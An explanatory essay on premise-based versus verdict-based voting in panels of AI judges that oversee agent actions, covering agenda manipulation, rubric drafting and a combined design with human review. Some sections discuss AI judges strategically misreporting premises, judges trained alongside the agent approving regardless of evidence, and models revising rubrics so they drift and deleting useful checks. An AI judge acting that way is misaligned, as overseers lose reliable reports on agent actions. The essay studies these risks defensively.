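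Premise voting can also do strictly better than verdict voting. In their example, three judges apply a rule that requires at least two of three tests to be met. In 40% of cases the first and third tests are met, but each judge has a 50% chance of noticing both and otherwise notices only one, with either equally likely. In another 30% of cases only the first test or only the third is met, and a judge who sees just one test met can't tell these cases from those where both are. Honest verdict voting is wrong 20% of the time. If judges who see only the first or only the third test met approve one time in five, the error rate falls to 17.2%, and no shared strategy for verdict voting does better. Honest premise voting is wrong 12.5% of the time, because one judge's evidence on the first test can combine with another's on the third.

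In large panels this advantage nearly always becomes negligible. De Clippel and Eliaz proved that, except in special cases, verdict voting has equilibria in which the probability of error tends to zero as the panel grows. Large panels of honest, 60%-accurate judges block almost every good action in a verdict vote, as shown earlier, but strategic judges can correct for this by sometimes approving actions when they don't find both premises true. With that accuracy, a judge finds both premises true 36% of the time for a good action and at most 24% of the time for a bad one. If judges always approve when they find both true, and approve at random 30% of the time when they don't, good actions get about 55% of the votes and bad ones at most 47%, so a very large panel almost always reaches the right verdict.

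People are unlikely to coordinate on such a strategy unprompted. But a team that knows its judges' accuracy can get the same benefit from honest votes by lowering the threshold, in this case to 30% of the panel. The theorem also requires judges to have independent information. AI judges share many of their errors, so a large AI panel would still fail whenever most of its members were misled in the same way.

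Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters (2014), in *Judgment aggregation in search for the truth*, asked which voting rules make the best use of private information when judges want the panel's answers to be true. In some cases the best rule is a quota rule, which accepts each premise if its share of yes votes exceeds a set level. The right level need not be one half. If users authorised 90% of all requests and three 80%-accurate judges split 2–1 against authorisation, the request is still 69% likely to be authorised, so one yes vote should be enough. De Clippel and Eliaz point out that at most one pair of quotas makes honest answers both efficient and an equilibrium, so the designer must know the judges' accuracy and the mix of cases precisely, and must change the quotas when either changes.

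### Is a useful lie hard to find?

Some theorists have suggested that a rule judges could manipulate in principle might be safe in practice if working out a successful lie took too long. Counting the votes in premise voting is fast, but *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* proved that deciding whether a judge can manipulate it is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly, and none exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

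The proof assumes that a judge wants as many of the panel's answers as possible to match its own. It uses a panel of three in which the third judge has the deciding vote on a long list of premises. The verdict depends on an arbitrarily complicated formula built from those premises. The ballot repeats the verdict so many times that getting the verdict it wants matters more to the third judge than any mismatches on the premises. The third judge can gain only by finding premise answers that make the formula true, which is a standard hard problem in computer science.

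A policy of "approve if and only if p and q" is simple enough that a judge can easily work out whether misreporting would help. Bredereck and Luo (2024), in *Complexity of Manipulation and Bribery in Premise-Based Judgment Aggregation with Simple Formulas*, studied verdicts that are plain lists of premises joined by "and" or by "or". They proved that finding out whether a judge can turn at least one unfavourable verdict in their favour takes time proportional to the size of the problem. The problem can become hard when a judge wants many connected verdicts at once. For example, if the judge wants as many matching verdicts as possible, the problem is easy when each verdict requires any one of two premises and hard when each requires any one of three. The database panel has only one verdict, so this difficulty doesn't arise there.

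Hardness results also describe the worst cases as problems grow, but oversight checklists are short. A judge facing ten yes/no criteria can submit only 1,024 ballots, and a computer given the other votes can quickly try them all. A judge who just wants to block doesn't need to search. Even much harder problems can be manageable in practice. In *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Manipulation and Bribery in Judgment Aggregation*, Conati, Niskanen and colleagues studied five other rules, including the distance-based rule that picks the closest consistent set of answers. They proved that manipulating these rules is, in the worst case, probably even harder than solving NP-complete problems, but they also wrote a program that finds manipulations in instances built from standard voting data.

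Because the calculation is easy, the team can also use it to check, for each request, whether any one judge could have reversed the verdict by answering differently. It can then send those cases to a person. Bredereck and Luo suggest this check as a test of robustness, since an honest mistake can change a result as easily as a lie.

### What could an AI judge gain?

Training could make an AI judge act as if it cares about the outcome. Suppose developers reward a judge whenever the panel's final verdict matches a trusted label. If a request is bad because no backup exists, the judge can help to block it by denying p, q or both. All these ballots can earn the same reward, so rewarding correct verdicts doesn't favour the ballot that gives the true reason. In the equilibrium that de Clippel and Eliaz constructed, judges use the premises as a code for the verdict and would earn as much reward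 as by voting directly on the verdict.

Rewarding each premise answer separately comes closer to producing a reason-oriented judge, but it can fail in another way. *Robust Information Aggregation Through Voting*, a theoretical study of large committees, finds that rewarding voters for matching their own votes to the truth is generally not enough. Suppose users authorised 90% of the training requests. A judge that always answers yes to p is then right 90% of the time, while one that reports what it finds is right 80% of the time. Training would favour the judge that always says yes, and a panel of such judges, however large, would never catch an unauthorised request. Training on equal numbers of authorised and unauthorised requests removes this particular incentive.

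A judge could also have a stake in the system under review. For example, developers might train the agent and its judge together and reward both when the agent finishes its task. Like the oil company owner, the judge would then gain from approval whatever the evidence. Neither method is strategy-proof when a judge has that incentive. Such a judge would do the same damage as a faulty one that always answers yes.

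Nobody has shown that AI judges misreport reasons to get the verdict they want. The theorems are about idealised voters, and none of these studies tested language models. Models are known to prefer their own outputs, but this bias in their assessments can arise regardless of how a panel counts votes. Ordinary voting records can't settle the matter, because a judge who denies both premises may be lying about one of them or showing a halo effect.

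An experiment could tell the two apart. The experimenters would give a judge the same case under two sets of instructions, one saying that the panel will vote on verdicts and the other saying that it will vote on premises. They would ask about p and q under both, and repeat each request to measure random variation. An honest judge's answer on p should not depend on how the panel counts the votes. If judges who reject q deny p more often when told that the panel will vote on premises, they are doing what Judge B did.

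## Can whoever writes the questions decide the outcome?

Whoever writes the questions can change the verdict, even if no judge lies. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) gives the example of a central bank whose chair wants the board to predict inflation. Only one of the three members expects prices to rise, so the chair removes the inflation question from the ballot. The board votes instead on whether GDP will grow and whether growth implies inflation.

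| | Will GDP grow? | Does growth imply inflation? | Will prices rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | no | yes | no |
| Member 3 | yes | no | no |
| Board's majority | yes (2–1) | yes (2–1) | no (2–1) |

Both new questions pass, and together they imply that prices will rise. The chair gets an inflation forecast from a board that would have voted it down if asked directly. This is *agenda manipulation*, which means changing the collective verdict by choosing which questions people vote on, without changing anyone's opinions.

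The chair took a risk, since a "no" on growth would have left inflation undecided. Dietrich's earlier paper, *Judgment aggregation: (im)possibility theorems* (2006), has a version without that risk. In the bank example, the chair would ask whether GDP will grow and whether prices will rise if and only if GDP grows. Any pair of answers now settles the inflation question. Member 1 expects both growth and inflation and Member 2 expects neither, so both answer yes to the second question. The board therefore answers yes to both questions and again forecasts inflation. If it had voted on growth and inflation directly, it would have forecast growth without inflation. The two ballots are logically equivalent, since a full set of answers to either one fixes the answers to the other, but they lead to opposite forecasts for inflation.

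The database panel is just as easy to manipulate. Someone who knows how Judges A, B and C are split can get the deletion approved by asking them about p and q, or block it by asking only for a verdict.

### What would it take to remove this power?

Dietrich defines three ways a voting procedure could be immune to the choice of agenda. He assumes that judges' own opinions stay the same whichever questions are on the ballot.

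- *Basic* insensitivity: a question that appears on two agendas gets the same answer on both.
- *Full* insensitivity: the same holds for claims that nobody votes on but that both agendas settle by implication.
- *Focal* insensitivity: the same holds, but only for claims that every judge accepts, openly or by implication.

On the bank's two equivalent ballots, majority voting passes the basic test, because the only question the ballots share is growth, and it gets a "yes" on both. It fails the full test, because the ballots imply different answers on inflation. Premise voting fails even the basic test, because the panel answers "no" to "Should the change run?" when that is the only question, but "yes" when p and q are also on the agenda and it derives the verdict from them.

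His results rest mainly on two conditions. One is independence (each question is decided only by the votes on it), which also helps to protect against misreporting. If it fails, a drafter can change an answer by adding or removing other questions. The other is *implicit consensus preservation*, which means that the panel respects anything all its judges agree on, even if it was never put to a vote. In the earlier five-judge checklist, each judge rejected a different criterion, so all five implicitly agreed that the change failed at least one. Every criterion still passed the premise vote, which overrode that agreement.

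Implicit consensus preservation requires the panel to adopt one judge's answers in full, although it can follow a different judge in the next case. If judges A, B and C hold three different complete sets of answers, they all implicitly agree that the truth is one of those three, so the panel must choose one of them. Common ways of combining rankings break this condition. Suppose three judges rank four chatbot answers and award 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. All three put the same answer second, and each of the others comes first, third and last once. The answer ranked second wins with 6 points, against 4 for each of the others, even though no judge ranked it first.

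Dietrich proved that for almost all agendas, dictatorship is the only rule that meets both conditions. The exceptions are agendas with at most two questions and agendas whose claims form a chain, such as "prices will rise by at most 1%", "by at most 2%" and "by at most 3%". On a chain, each board member's opinion is equivalent to a cut-off point, and majority voting selects the middle one.

An agenda of p, q and the verdict is no exception, although the earlier dictatorship theorem did not apply to it when the policy was fixed. Answering "yes" only when every judge does no longer works, because with Judges A, B and C it rejects both premises, and no judge rejects both. Full insensitivity is even harder, because once an agenda has two questions, only dictatorship and rules that ignore the votes entirely achieve it.

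In the 2006 paper, Dietrich had already argued that independence is too strong a requirement, because it stops a group from accepting a conclusion on the strength of its premises. He proposed requiring it only for the premises. If the premises are logically independent and determine the answer to everything else on the agenda, and the number of judges is odd, then majority voting on each premise is the only method that always gives complete and consistent answers, treats all judges alike and all premises alike, and never counts extra support for a premise against it.

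But somebody must still choose the premises, and Dietrich left open how. "GDP will grow" and "prices will rise" meet his conditions. "GDP will grow" and "prices will rise if and only if GDP grows" also meet them, but give the opposite forecast. His proposal makes premise voting consistent but does not reduce the drafter's power.

### How far can the questions move the verdict?

Miyashita worked out the limits of this power in *Agenda Manipulation Under Doctrinal Paradox* (2026). The paper's example is a court that convicts a defendant if two conditions both hold or a third does. The same votes can be applied to the database case if the company adds an exception to its policy, so that a change may run if the user authorised it (p) and it can be undone (q), or if it is on a list of approved maintenance jobs (r).

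| | p | q | r | Verdict | p or r | q or r | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | no | approve | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no | block | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | no | no | yes | approve | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | no | yes | no | approve | yes | yes | no |

The drafter has at least four ways to put the policy to the panel:

- A vote on the verdict approves the change, 2–1.
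- A vote on p, q and r blocks it, because only q passes.
- A vote on "p or r" and "q or r" approves it, because both pass.
- A vote on "p and q" and on r blocks it, because both fail.

The last two agendas come from two standard ways of writing a rule. A rule is in *conjunctive normal form* when it joins clauses with "and" and uses only "or" inside each clause, as in "(p or r) and (q or r)". It is in *disjunctive normal form* when "and" and "or" swap places, as in "(p and q) or r". Any rule built from "and" and "or" can take either form.

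Miyashita proved that for every set of votes, the conjunctive form gives the most lenient result of any equivalent agenda and the disjunctive form gives the strictest. Everyone who accepts "X and Y" also accepts X and accepts Y, so splitting that question in two can only help approval. Everyone who accepts X or accepts Y also accepts "X or Y", so keeping that question whole can only help too. The most lenient agenda therefore splits every "and" and keeps every "or" together, and the strictest does the reverse. The result holds for any voting threshold, provided the panel uses the same one for every question and an extra "yes" never counts against a claim.

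Under a plain all-must-pass policy, the two extremes are voting on each premise and voting on the verdict, in the order that *Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice* established. Mixed rules give the drafter more influence over the outcome. If three judges answer p, q and r at random, the two extreme agendas disagree in 84 of 512 cases, or 16.4%, compared with 9.4% for "p and q" alone.

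Graded answers don't remove the problem. When Miyashita let the judges answer on a four-step scale and took medians, the four agendas gave four different results, ranging from full acceptance to full rejection.

The theorem doesn't cover questions that contain "not", and these can push the verdict outside its range. Under the original policy, suppose that Judge A accepts both p and q, Judge B accepts only p, and Judge C accepts neither. Voting on p and q blocks the change, and so does voting on the verdict, so the theorem's upper and lower limits are both "block". But the drafter could ask about p and then ask whether the two tests have the same answer. Judges A and B accept p, and Judges A and C say the answers are the same, so both questions pass 2–1. The panel then has to conclude that both tests are met, and the change runs even though only Judge A is in favour. The second question contains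 an implicit "not", as the central bank's "if and only if" did, because it means "both tests are met, or both are not".

In simpler cases, a team can treat "not p" as a premise of its own and still use the theorem. This works for simple majority voting on a panel with an odd number of members, which treats "yes" and "no" alike. It fails with a two-thirds threshold, because defeating p takes a little more than a third of the votes but accepting "not p" takes two-thirds.

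### Splitting and merging criteria

Rubric writers redraft agendas all the time, usually with no verdict in mind. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing one thing per criterion and splitting most criteria that contain the word "and". If every criterion must pass, splitting them doesn't change the verdict of a single consistent judge. When a panel votes on each criterion, splitting can make approval easier but never harder.

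Merging criteria has the opposite effect. In the five-judge checklist, every criterion passed 4–1. If the drafter merges any three of them into one, the three judges who each rejected one of those criteria all reject the merged one. It fails 3–2, and the panel blocks a change that it would have approved under the separate criteria, even though the written standard is logically the same.

How much the drafter can influence the outcome depends on how the judges disagree. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) uses a majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on each assertion. Much of their disagreement comes from strictness, with Gemini the strictest. If judges differ only in strictness, each accepts everything a stricter judge accepts. The majority then always matches the middle judge, so splitting or merging questions won't change the result. The benchmark's judges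 don't fit this pattern exactly, but a panel whose members differ mainly in strictness still gives a drafter less to exploit than a panel of specialists does, at least while the questions avoid "not".

When judges award points instead of voting, the way criteria are divided can affect the score even if there is only one judge. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) proposes a test in which a compound criterion worth P points is split into N smaller ones worth P/N each, and the same grader marks the same answers again. It predicts that scores will rise when the parts were joined by "and", because answers can now earn partial credit, and fall when they were joined by "or". For example, Judge B thinks the deletion met only one part of "authorised and undoable", so it gets nothing if that is a single ten-point criterion but five points if the criterion is split in two. For criteria that deduct points,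 the predictions reverse. Checking for changes in opposite directions is useful because a grader that had merely become more lenient would raise both kinds of score.

All this assumes that a judge answers the question it is asked. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, kept the responses fixed and reversed the meaning of the criteria. The judge should have reversed every verdict, but it did so for only 16.8% of responses written by one model, Gemma, and 32.2% of those written by another, LLaMA. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria and the researchers checked them by hand, so some reversals may have been imperfect, but that is unlikely to explain a shortfall this large. If a judge says "yes" to both a question and its opposite, the drafter can influence the outcome by choosing which one to ask, which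 is a cruder power than any in Dietrich's theory.

Splitting a judgment into the smallest possible questions isn't always best either. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that a judge who gives one overall verdict with a detailed rubric assesses completeness better than one who checks small items separately. Checking small items can make it harder to notice that something is missing from the whole.

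### Content against form

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested changes to what a checklist demands separately from changes to its layout. They used one judge at a time, so their results concern the judge's answers, not how votes are counted. The judge assessed 72 reports by an AI agent on the security weaknesses of an invented cloud system. The researchers had planted the weaknesses, so they knew that 24 reports were correct and 48 were flawed. A report passed only if the judge answered "yes" to every check.

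They compared six hand-written checks per system with twelve written by Claude Opus 5.5 and presented each set in three ways. The table shows the share of correct reports that passed.

| | Separate yes/no checks | The same checks as one paragraph | Each check scored 1–5, with 4 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written checks | 95.8% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Model-written checks | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |

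All six versions caught every flawed report. Switching the judge among three Claude models made little difference. With separate checks, the hand-written rubric passed 95.8% to 100% of correct reports, and the model-written one passed 0% to 4.2%. Nearly all the model-written checks that failed correct reports required something outside the task, such as a recommendation to turn off anonymous access.

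These judges clearly responded to the content of the checks, unlike the judge that ignored reversed criteria. But these judges and the rubric writer were all Claude models, so other judges may vary more.

Adding checks did no harm when they covered the right things, so the checklist's length wasn't the main problem. Going from two hand-written checks to six raised the share of flawed reports caught from 52.1% to 100%, while the share of correct reports passed stayed at 95.8%.

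The form of the checks mattered on one dataset, RAGTruth, which contains AI answers and summaries that people have labelled as faithful to their sources or not. The judge passed 41.2% of the faithful responses when it answered ten model-written checks one by one, and 75.0% when it read the same ten as a paragraph. If a response must pass every check, a consistent judge would reach the same verdict both ways. Asgari and colleagues think a judge reading the paragraph doesn't fail an otherwise faithful answer over one borderline inference.

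Splitting a standard into separate checks makes a panel of consistent judges more lenient, if anything, but here it made a single judge much stricter. Both effects could apply to a panel voting on ten checks, and only a test on the team's own cases would show which is larger.

Changing the decision rule also had a large effect. Allowing one "no" raised the share of correct reports passed by another model-written rubric from 5.6% to 69.4%, while three rounds of rewording left it at 5.6%. But allowing one failure is a change of policy, not of form. For the database, it would mean running changes that nobody can undo.

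### Rubrics that models revise

A drafter can change the outcome without meaning to. Asgari and colleagues asked Claude models to review the rubrics for ambiguity and gaps over four rounds, which many teams would consider routine maintenance. The hand-written rubric had passed 97.2% of a larger set of 108 correct reports. Opus revised it in two separate runs, and the resulting versions passed 5.6% and 11.1%. The model had mostly added demands for advice on fixing the problems, which was not part of the task.

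A second rubric drifted towards leniency. Opus had first learned from 36 labelled reports to add an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. During later reviews without labels, it deleted that question in nearly every system, once calling it "vague". The share of reports caught for omitting a weakness that the original rubric didn't cover fell from 100% to 25.0% in one run and 8.3% in the other. Claude Sonnet kept the question but turned it into a closed list of expected items, which also cut the share to 25.0%.

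Letting the model test its own rubric didn't help. In every round, it wrote reports that it thought should pass or fail, and the judge agreed with it on 71 or 72 of the 72. The rubric still passed only 5.6% of the correct reports, because the model had written its tests to the same mistaken standard. Revising the rubric once, based on the 36 labelled reports, raised the pass rate for correct reports to over 80%.

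### Safeguards

Fixing the questions before anyone sees the case helps protect against this. The central bank's chair could not have picked questions that would decide the outcome without knowing how the board was divided. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) describes a system that turns each rubric and its rule for combining the answers into a fixed procedure before it sees any response.

Fixing the questions early stops a drafter from targeting a particular case, but not from favoring one verdict across all cases. A drafter who always prefers approval can choose the conjunctive normal form without knowing the votes, since it is never stricter than any equivalent agenda. Asgari and colleagues cite research in which people's criteria changed as they graded, so a rubric fixed too early will also miss what its writers would have learned from real cases.

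A team can also check whether the wording could have changed the verdict. Once each judge has answered p, q and r, software can work out their answers to every "and"/"or" question built from them and count the votes under both normal forms, without querying the judges again. If the two results match, no equivalent agenda without "not" would have changed the verdict. If they differ, the verdict depends on how the questions were drafted, and a person should review the case. Some rules produce many questions (ten alternative routes to approval with two conditions each give 1,024 clauses in conjunctive normal form), but software can handle them easily.

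The calculation covers only rearrangements of the answers the judges gave. It can't show how a judge would have answered a differently worded question, and it doesn't apply when somebody adds or drops a requirement. To check for those changes, a team has to compare the old and new rubrics. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) prompts a model to identify which requirements a revision has lost, weakened, broadened or duplicated, without showing it any responses or labels. Models readily approved their own drift in the security task, so a comparison without labels seems too weak to rely on alone.

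Asgari and colleagues tested a stricter control that treats a change to a rubric like a change to software. Checks that fail the same report equally share the credit if the report was flawed, or the blame if it was correct. A check has a "unique catch" if it was the only one to fail some flawed report. Of the 186 checks that models deleted during self-review, 78 had a unique catch and only 2 had any blame, so the reviews were removing useful checks and keeping the harmful ones.

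Their best gate blocks deleting any check that catches something the others miss, adding any check that fails a correct report, and making any change to checks that came from people or labelled examples. In the security task, it kept nine of ten revised rubrics within 5 points of their starting quality. A simpler gate, which accepted any revision that did no harm on a small labelled set, let through a revision that cut the share of correct reports passed from 95.8% to 70.8% on other systems.

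The stronger gate worked less well on a set of conversation summaries, recovering only about half of what self-review had lost. Much of what the rubric had gained from labels there was in single clauses inside longer checks, and freezing whole checks only partly protected those clauses.

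## How should an oversight system choose between the two methods?

The choice depends on more than accuracy. A team often doesn't know how accurate its judges are, and it may also want the panel to explain its verdicts and decide consistently. For example, a user may ask why the panel blocked a deletion, and may expect it to treat a similar request the same way next month.

### Answering for reasons

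Pettit wants groups to settle their reasons collectively because people need to be able to challenge a group that has power over them. They can do so only if the group is what Pettit calls "conversable", meaning that they know its reasons and can expect it to stand by them. If the database panel finds that the user authorised the deletion and that the company can undo it, but blocks it anyway, the user has nothing to argue against.

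Each judge could instead give separate reasons, as appeal court judges do. Pettit replies that a group outlasts its members and often has too many to question individually. AI panels are small, but teams replace their models often, so a user who appeals after six months may find none of the original judges still in service. However, software can keep every judge's answers indefinitely, so the point about groups outlasting their members is weaker for AI panels than for parliaments.

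Pettit's other main argument is that the result of a verdict vote depends both on which premises have majority support and on how much those majorities overlap, and the overlap has no bearing on whether the deletion is acceptable. He also suspects that voting on verdicts makes it easier to hide a prejudice or to stop thinking early. For example, a judge who finds no backup can vote to block without checking the authorisation.

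Premise voting can impose a verdict that most members reject. Pettit considers a case from Kornhauser and Sager in which a court must grant a retrial if the trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Each ground fails 2–1, so a vote on the grounds denies a retrial that two of the three judges would grant.

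Pettit agrees that denying the retrial is implausible, but thinks a group that reasons collectively can avoid it. The group could treat the majority for a retrial as more compelling than the vote on either ground, and revise one of those votes. It could vote on the single question of whether at least one ground was present. Or it could dismiss a ground only when every judge rejects it, since wrongly denying a retrial is the worse mistake.

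These repairs work, but they weaken the case for voting on reasons. Revising a premise to fit the verdict requires knowing the verdict first, and the votes don't show which premise to revise. Asking a single combined question amounts to voting on the verdict. Requiring unanimity to dismiss a ground does let the reasons determine the verdict, but both methods then give the same result, as they do for the database if every judge must accept every premise. Pettit's argument is a good reason for a panel to keep a collective record of its reasons, but a weaker one for letting that record override the judges' verdicts in every case.

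Discussion might remove some conflicts before the votes are counted. In *Collectivizing Public Reason*, Moen defends a deliberative procedure because it encourages members to share information and leads to the outcomes they find most acceptable. A team would still need a rule for the conflicts that remain.

### Voting on how to vote

Legal scholars disagree about which method courts should use. Nash reports in *A context-sensitive voting protocol paradigm for multimember courts* that John Rogers wants courts always to vote on outcomes, while David Post and Steven Salop want them always to vote on issues. Kornhauser and Sager propose a metavote, in which each court would choose its own method. Before voting, the judges would discuss whether the outcome or its rationale matters more, whether the issues are independent, how serious the consequences are, and how the choice would affect the management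 of lower courts and the court itself.

*Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991) shows what can happen without an agreed method. An Arizona court had convicted Oreste Fulminante of murder, partly because of a confession he had made to a fellow inmate. The inmate was a paid FBI informant who had offered to protect him from other prisoners. The state's supreme court ordered a new trial without that confession, and the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the order.

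The case raised three questions: whether the informant coerced the confession, whether courts may excuse the use of a coerced confession as harmless error, and whether its use was harmless here. Fulminante should get a new trial if the answer to the first is yes, unless the answers to the other two are also yes. The opinions each justice joined show how they answered.

| Justices | Did the informant coerce the confession? | May courts excuse such errors as harmless? | Was this error harmless? | Where their own answers lead |
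|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | yes | no | no | new trial |
| Scalia | yes | yes | yes | conviction stands |
| Kennedy | no | yes | no | conviction stands |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | no | yes | yes | conviction stands |
| Souter | no | yes | no view given | conviction stands |
| Majority | yes (5–4) | yes (5–4) | no (5–3) | conviction stands (5–4) |

If every justice had voted on the outcome according to their own answers to the three questions, the conviction would have stood, but the majority answer on each question led to a new trial. Fulminante got the new trial, 5–4, because of Justice Kennedy's vote. Kennedy did not think the informant had coerced the confession, but he followed the majority on that question and agreed that using the confession at trial was not harmless.

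In effect, one justice voted on the issues and the other eight voted on the outcome. Nash describes this as a general fault of American courts, where judges choose between the methods without a standard, sometimes differently within a single case, and usually without acknowledging that they have a choice.

A metavote would make the choice of method explicit, but it can be redundant if judges hold it after they know how the votes will fall. In the database example, Judges B and C want to block the deletion, and verdict voting blocks it. If judges back the method that gives the result they want, B and C will choose verdict voting. If judges vote this way whenever the two methods conflict, the side that wins the verdict vote will also have enough votes to win the metavote, so the result will be the same as in an ordinary verdict vote.

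Kornhauser and Sager expect the court to justify its choice, which should discourage this. As Pettit reads them, the justification could itself consist of premises, such as that voting on the issues would lead to a certain result and that the court ought to avoid that result. But different majorities could accept each premise while only a minority accepts both, and the court would then face the same choice between methods again.

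Nash also expects judges to disagree about how to apply Kornhauser and Sager's factors, and prefers clearer distinctions that treat all kinds of cases alike. An AI team can avoid most of this disagreement by choosing the method for each type of action in advance. It could use premise voting for renaming a column and verdict voting for irreversible deletions, where a wrong approval does far more harm than a wrong block.

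### People prefer the kinder result

Bonnefon, in *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, tested which method people choose when the two conflict. He showed 1,092 people the votes of seven administrators on whether an employee fitted a job profile. Four thought the employee was young and four thought the employee trilingual, but only two thought the employee was both. The participants read about both methods, then said which they agreed with more and which was simpler.

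Support for voting on the criteria was 35% when nobody wanted the job and 50% when the job was highly sought after. That method gave the employee the job in both cases, so people liked it better when the job was a reward. Support was slightly higher, at 42% and 52%, when the second criterion was management experience, which young people rarely have. Most people found a single vote on the whole profile simpler, and their views on simplicity predicted their choice much better than the type of job did.

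A later study, *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox* (Bonnefon, 2009), showed the same people two versions of the same votes. Of 260 participants, 61% accepted the result of voting on each trait when the experts had judged whether an employee was "competent" and "motivated", but 45% did when the words were "incompetent" and "unmotivated". In a second experiment with 244 people, the question joined the traits with "or", and the share who accepted the verdict vote fell from 57% to 44% when the words became negative. Both shifts favoured the employee. Everyone saw the positive version first, so the order may have contributed.

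These participants seem to have had no firm view about which method was right. A human reviewer who sees that the votes on the premises support a deletion but the votes on the verdict oppose it may also pick whichever result feels kinder. Asking the reviewer whether a backup exists would be safer than asking which count should decide.

There is some evidence that people accept decisions more readily when a group works through the reasons. Bonnefon cites a study by Hastie and colleagues in which juries that discussed the evidence before the verdict worked more thoroughly and were more satisfied. He also cites an experiment by Kameda, in which participants who disagreed with the group's judgment accepted it more after discussing its elements. Both studies are about how people deliberate, so they support discussing the reasons more than they support any way of counting votes.

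### Records and costs

The methods also differ in how many answers they need and in what those answers let an auditor check later.

| | Verdict voting | Premise voting | Collecting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from 3 judges with 2 premises | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Answers from 5 judges with 10 premises | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| What the log contains | who approved and who blocked | who rejected which premise | both |
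| What an auditor can check | whether the verdict was right | whether each finding was right and the verdict follows | also whether each judge's verdict fits that judge's answers |
| If judges disagree about the rule | the panel still reaches a verdict | the panel has no verdict until somebody settles the rule | the verdict vote is available in the meantime |
| If the rule omits something important | a judge can take it into account | no vote reflects it | it may appear as a mismatch |

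The number of answers overstates the difference in cost, because a judge can answer several premises in one request, although some judges become less accurate when they do. A panel can also save answers by stopping early. Nash describes a hypothetical appeal in which the court first votes on whether there was an error, and votes on whether it was harmless only if there was one. Similarly, if the database panel rejects p, the deletion is blocked and the panel needn't consider q. When half of all requests pass each test, three judges then give 4.5 answers on average instead of six. But if the panel stops early, a user who obtains the missing authorisation may then be refused again because there is no backup.

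### When judges disagree about the rule

Premise voting needs an agreed decision rule. Pettit accepts that a large electorate will rarely have one, but points out that many smaller bodies, such as promotions committees and trustees, receive their criteria from outside. A database panel is in the same position if the company has written a policy. If the policy is missing or unclear, the judges could vote on the rule too. Mongin (2018), in *The Present and Future of Judgement Aggregation Theory*, lists as an open question whether they should do so.

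If all three judges accept "approve if and only if p and q", voting on the rule too doesn't remove the conflict. The rule passes 3–0, and the panel still accepts both premises while voting 2–1 to block. When the judges disagree about the rule, the conflict can get worse. Suppose they all agree that a change must pass both tests, but Judge A knows that a court has ordered the company to keep the records and so thinks the two tests aren't enough.

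| | p | q | Are p and q enough? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | no | block |
| Judge B | yes | no | yes | block |
| Judge C | no | yes | yes | block |
| Majority | yes (2–1) | yes (2–1) | yes (2–1) | block (3–0) |

The rule has become a third premise, and premise voting now runs a deletion that all three judges oppose.

A disagreement about the rule can also hide a conflict between the two methods. Suppose there is no court order, and Judge B thinks that passing either test is enough, while A and C think a change must pass both. B accepts the authorisation and so approves, making the verdict vote 2–1 to approve. The panel also accepts p, q and the stricter rule, so premise voting approves too. But B's approval depends on a rule that the panel has rejected. If the panel's rule is applied to each judge's findings, B's vote becomes a "no" and the panel blocks the deletion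 2–1.

The judges should therefore know the rule before they assess a case. Mongin doubts that a legal doctrine should be put to a vote alongside the facts, and suggests that it may be a command rather than a proposition. The same is true of a company's policy. The company decides whether deletions need a backup, and the judges determine whether one exists. Judges can still report that the policy seems to omit something, and the people responsible for it can amend it for later cases. Until there is a usable policy, the panel can vote on verdicts and keep its judges' reasons, which will help whoever writes the policy.

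### A combined design

A team can collect enough answers to use both methods, so it doesn't have to choose one for every request. The following design is a proposal that a team should test on its own cases before relying on it.

1. Before any request arrives, the team writes down the premises, the decision rule and the default outcome if the counts conflict.
2. Each judge answers every premise with "yes", "no" or "can't tell". In a separate request, each judge gives a verdict and names any reason that the premises leave out.
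3. Software works out three results: the rule applied to the panel's majorities, the majority of the judges' stated verdicts, and the majority of the verdicts implied by each judge's own answers.
4. If all three results match, the system acts on them and logs every answer.
5. If they don't match, the system holds the action and sends a person the premises on which the judges disagreed, together with any extra reasons.
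6. If nobody can review the case in time, the system takes the more cautious outcome.

With the original three judges, the majority answers on p and q imply "approve", but most of the judges' stated verdicts are "block", as are most of the verdicts implied by their individual answers. Each judge's verdict fits their own answers, so nobody has departed from the policy and this is a true doctrinal paradox. The log shows that Judge C disputes p and Judge B disputes q, so the reviewer can start with whichever is quicker to check, probably the backup. If there is no backup, the system blocks the deletion and tells the user why. If there is one, the reviewer asks the user to confirm the authorisation.

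Each review also shows which judge was wrong about which premise. If the judges agree on every premise but most of them still vote to block, the software instead sends the reviewer the judges' extra reasons.

Suppose every premise must hold and the judges are consistent. If the default in the last step is to block an action whenever the two methods conflict, the system makes exactly the same decisions as verdict voting, the stricter method. The premise answers then improve the record but don't change any outcome. Only reviewing the conflicts can let the good actions through without also letting through the bad ones.

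How much this helps depends on how often a human reviewer can step in. The next table shows results for three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time on each premise, assuming that half of all requests pass each test and that the reviewer is always right. Wrong approvals and wrong blocks are shares of all requests.

| | Requests reviewed | Wrong approvals | Wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
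| Premise voting alone | 0% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Verdict voting alone | 0% | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| Combined design | 3.8% | 3.5% | 4.9% |
| Combined design, plus review of any approval with a "no" on a premise | 18.2% | 0.2% | 4.9% |

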